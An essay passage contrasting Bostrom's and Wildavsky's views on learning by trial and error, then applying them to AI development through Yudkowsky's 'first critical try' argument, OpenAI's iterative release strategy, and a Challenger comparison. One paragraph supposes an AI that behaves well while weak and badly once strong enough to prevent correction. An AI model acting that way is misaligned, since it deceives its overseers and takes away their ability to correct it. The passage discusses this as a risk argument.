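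In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we can't use trial and error for existential risks, dangers that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because we would have no chance to learn from the error. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued almost the reverse in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought that if we forbid every trial until someone proves it harmless, we also lose what trials teach us about safety, and we may end up worse off.

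They disagree less than it seems, because each is right about a different kind of loss. Suppose that 1,000 trials each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. If an accident hurts a few people, we should expect about one, and what we learn from it makes later trials safer. If an accident ends everything, we have a 37 per cent chance of getting through all 1,000 trials, and nobody would be left to learn from an accident.

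Wildavsky's argument therefore holds when losses are bounded and people can recover enough to use what they learned. The TGN1412 trial meets these conditions because other researchers could learn from it, even though the worst-affected volunteer spent months in hospital and lost toes and parts of his fingers. A rule against all first trials in humans would have prevented it, but would also have stopped every new medicine, including harmless ones that save lives. Bostrom's argument holds when the loss would leave no one able to recover. In that case, the benefits of later trials count in favour of the dangerous one only if we survive it.

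We still have to work out which case we are in. Nobody can learn by trial whether the worst outcome of a trial is recoverable, so somebody has to argue beforehand that it is, and Ord and colleagues' formula applies to that argument too. Often the best answer is to look for a smaller trial. Zucker's accelerator let physicists use Wildavsky's method, making bounded mistakes about nitrogen, to answer the kind of question that Bostrom says we can't settle by experiment.

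Refusing a trial can also be dangerous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that doing nothing is one of the options, so we have to compare it with the others even when the probabilities are rough and experts dispute them.

### Second chances in AI development

Whpearson's other modern example was the creation of AI. One reader of *Winning is Hard* replied that people already have far more data than they can process, so an AI with better hardware could solve many problems without new trials. Whpearson doubted that the data were good enough, for example, to design policies that improve what matters in life. Both may be right about different problems. A better reasoner can learn more from the same evidence, but if nothing in the diner's experience bears on fugu, she cannot work out by thinking that it is poisonous.

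The harder dispute is over whether AI developers will get a second chance after a serious failure. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that they won't, because everyone will die if people fail to align a dangerously capable AI with human interests on the "first critical try". OpenAI argued in 2023 for releasing less powerful systems first and learning from them, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

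So neither side wants to rely on trial and error with a system that could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones. A tenant who raises the pressure in a boiler a little at a time is safe if the boiler creaks before it bursts. If it gives no warning, or if the cause of bursting appears only at high pressure, a long record of safe use is weak evidence that the next increase will be safe. OpenAI's approach is Wildavsky's, and it works for failures that show up early and do limited damage. It gives much less protection against an AI that behaves well while it is weak and badly once it is strong enough to prevent correction.

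*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA about the launch. The title refers to the principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before we take it seriously. The paper argues that we can apply this principle to AI without objective probabilities, because the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and risk managers routinely have to work with experts' rough judgements. The principle may be a problem when probabilities are very small, since it would forbid almost anything if someone claimed a big enough disaster, but the paper says the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny".

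This is a good reason to investigate before proceeding, but it doesn't establish the probability. The physicists in 1945 could at least compare two rates of energy flow and find the temperature at which the danger would be greatest. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI systems more capable than current ones, so both sides have to argue from how weaker systems have behaved.
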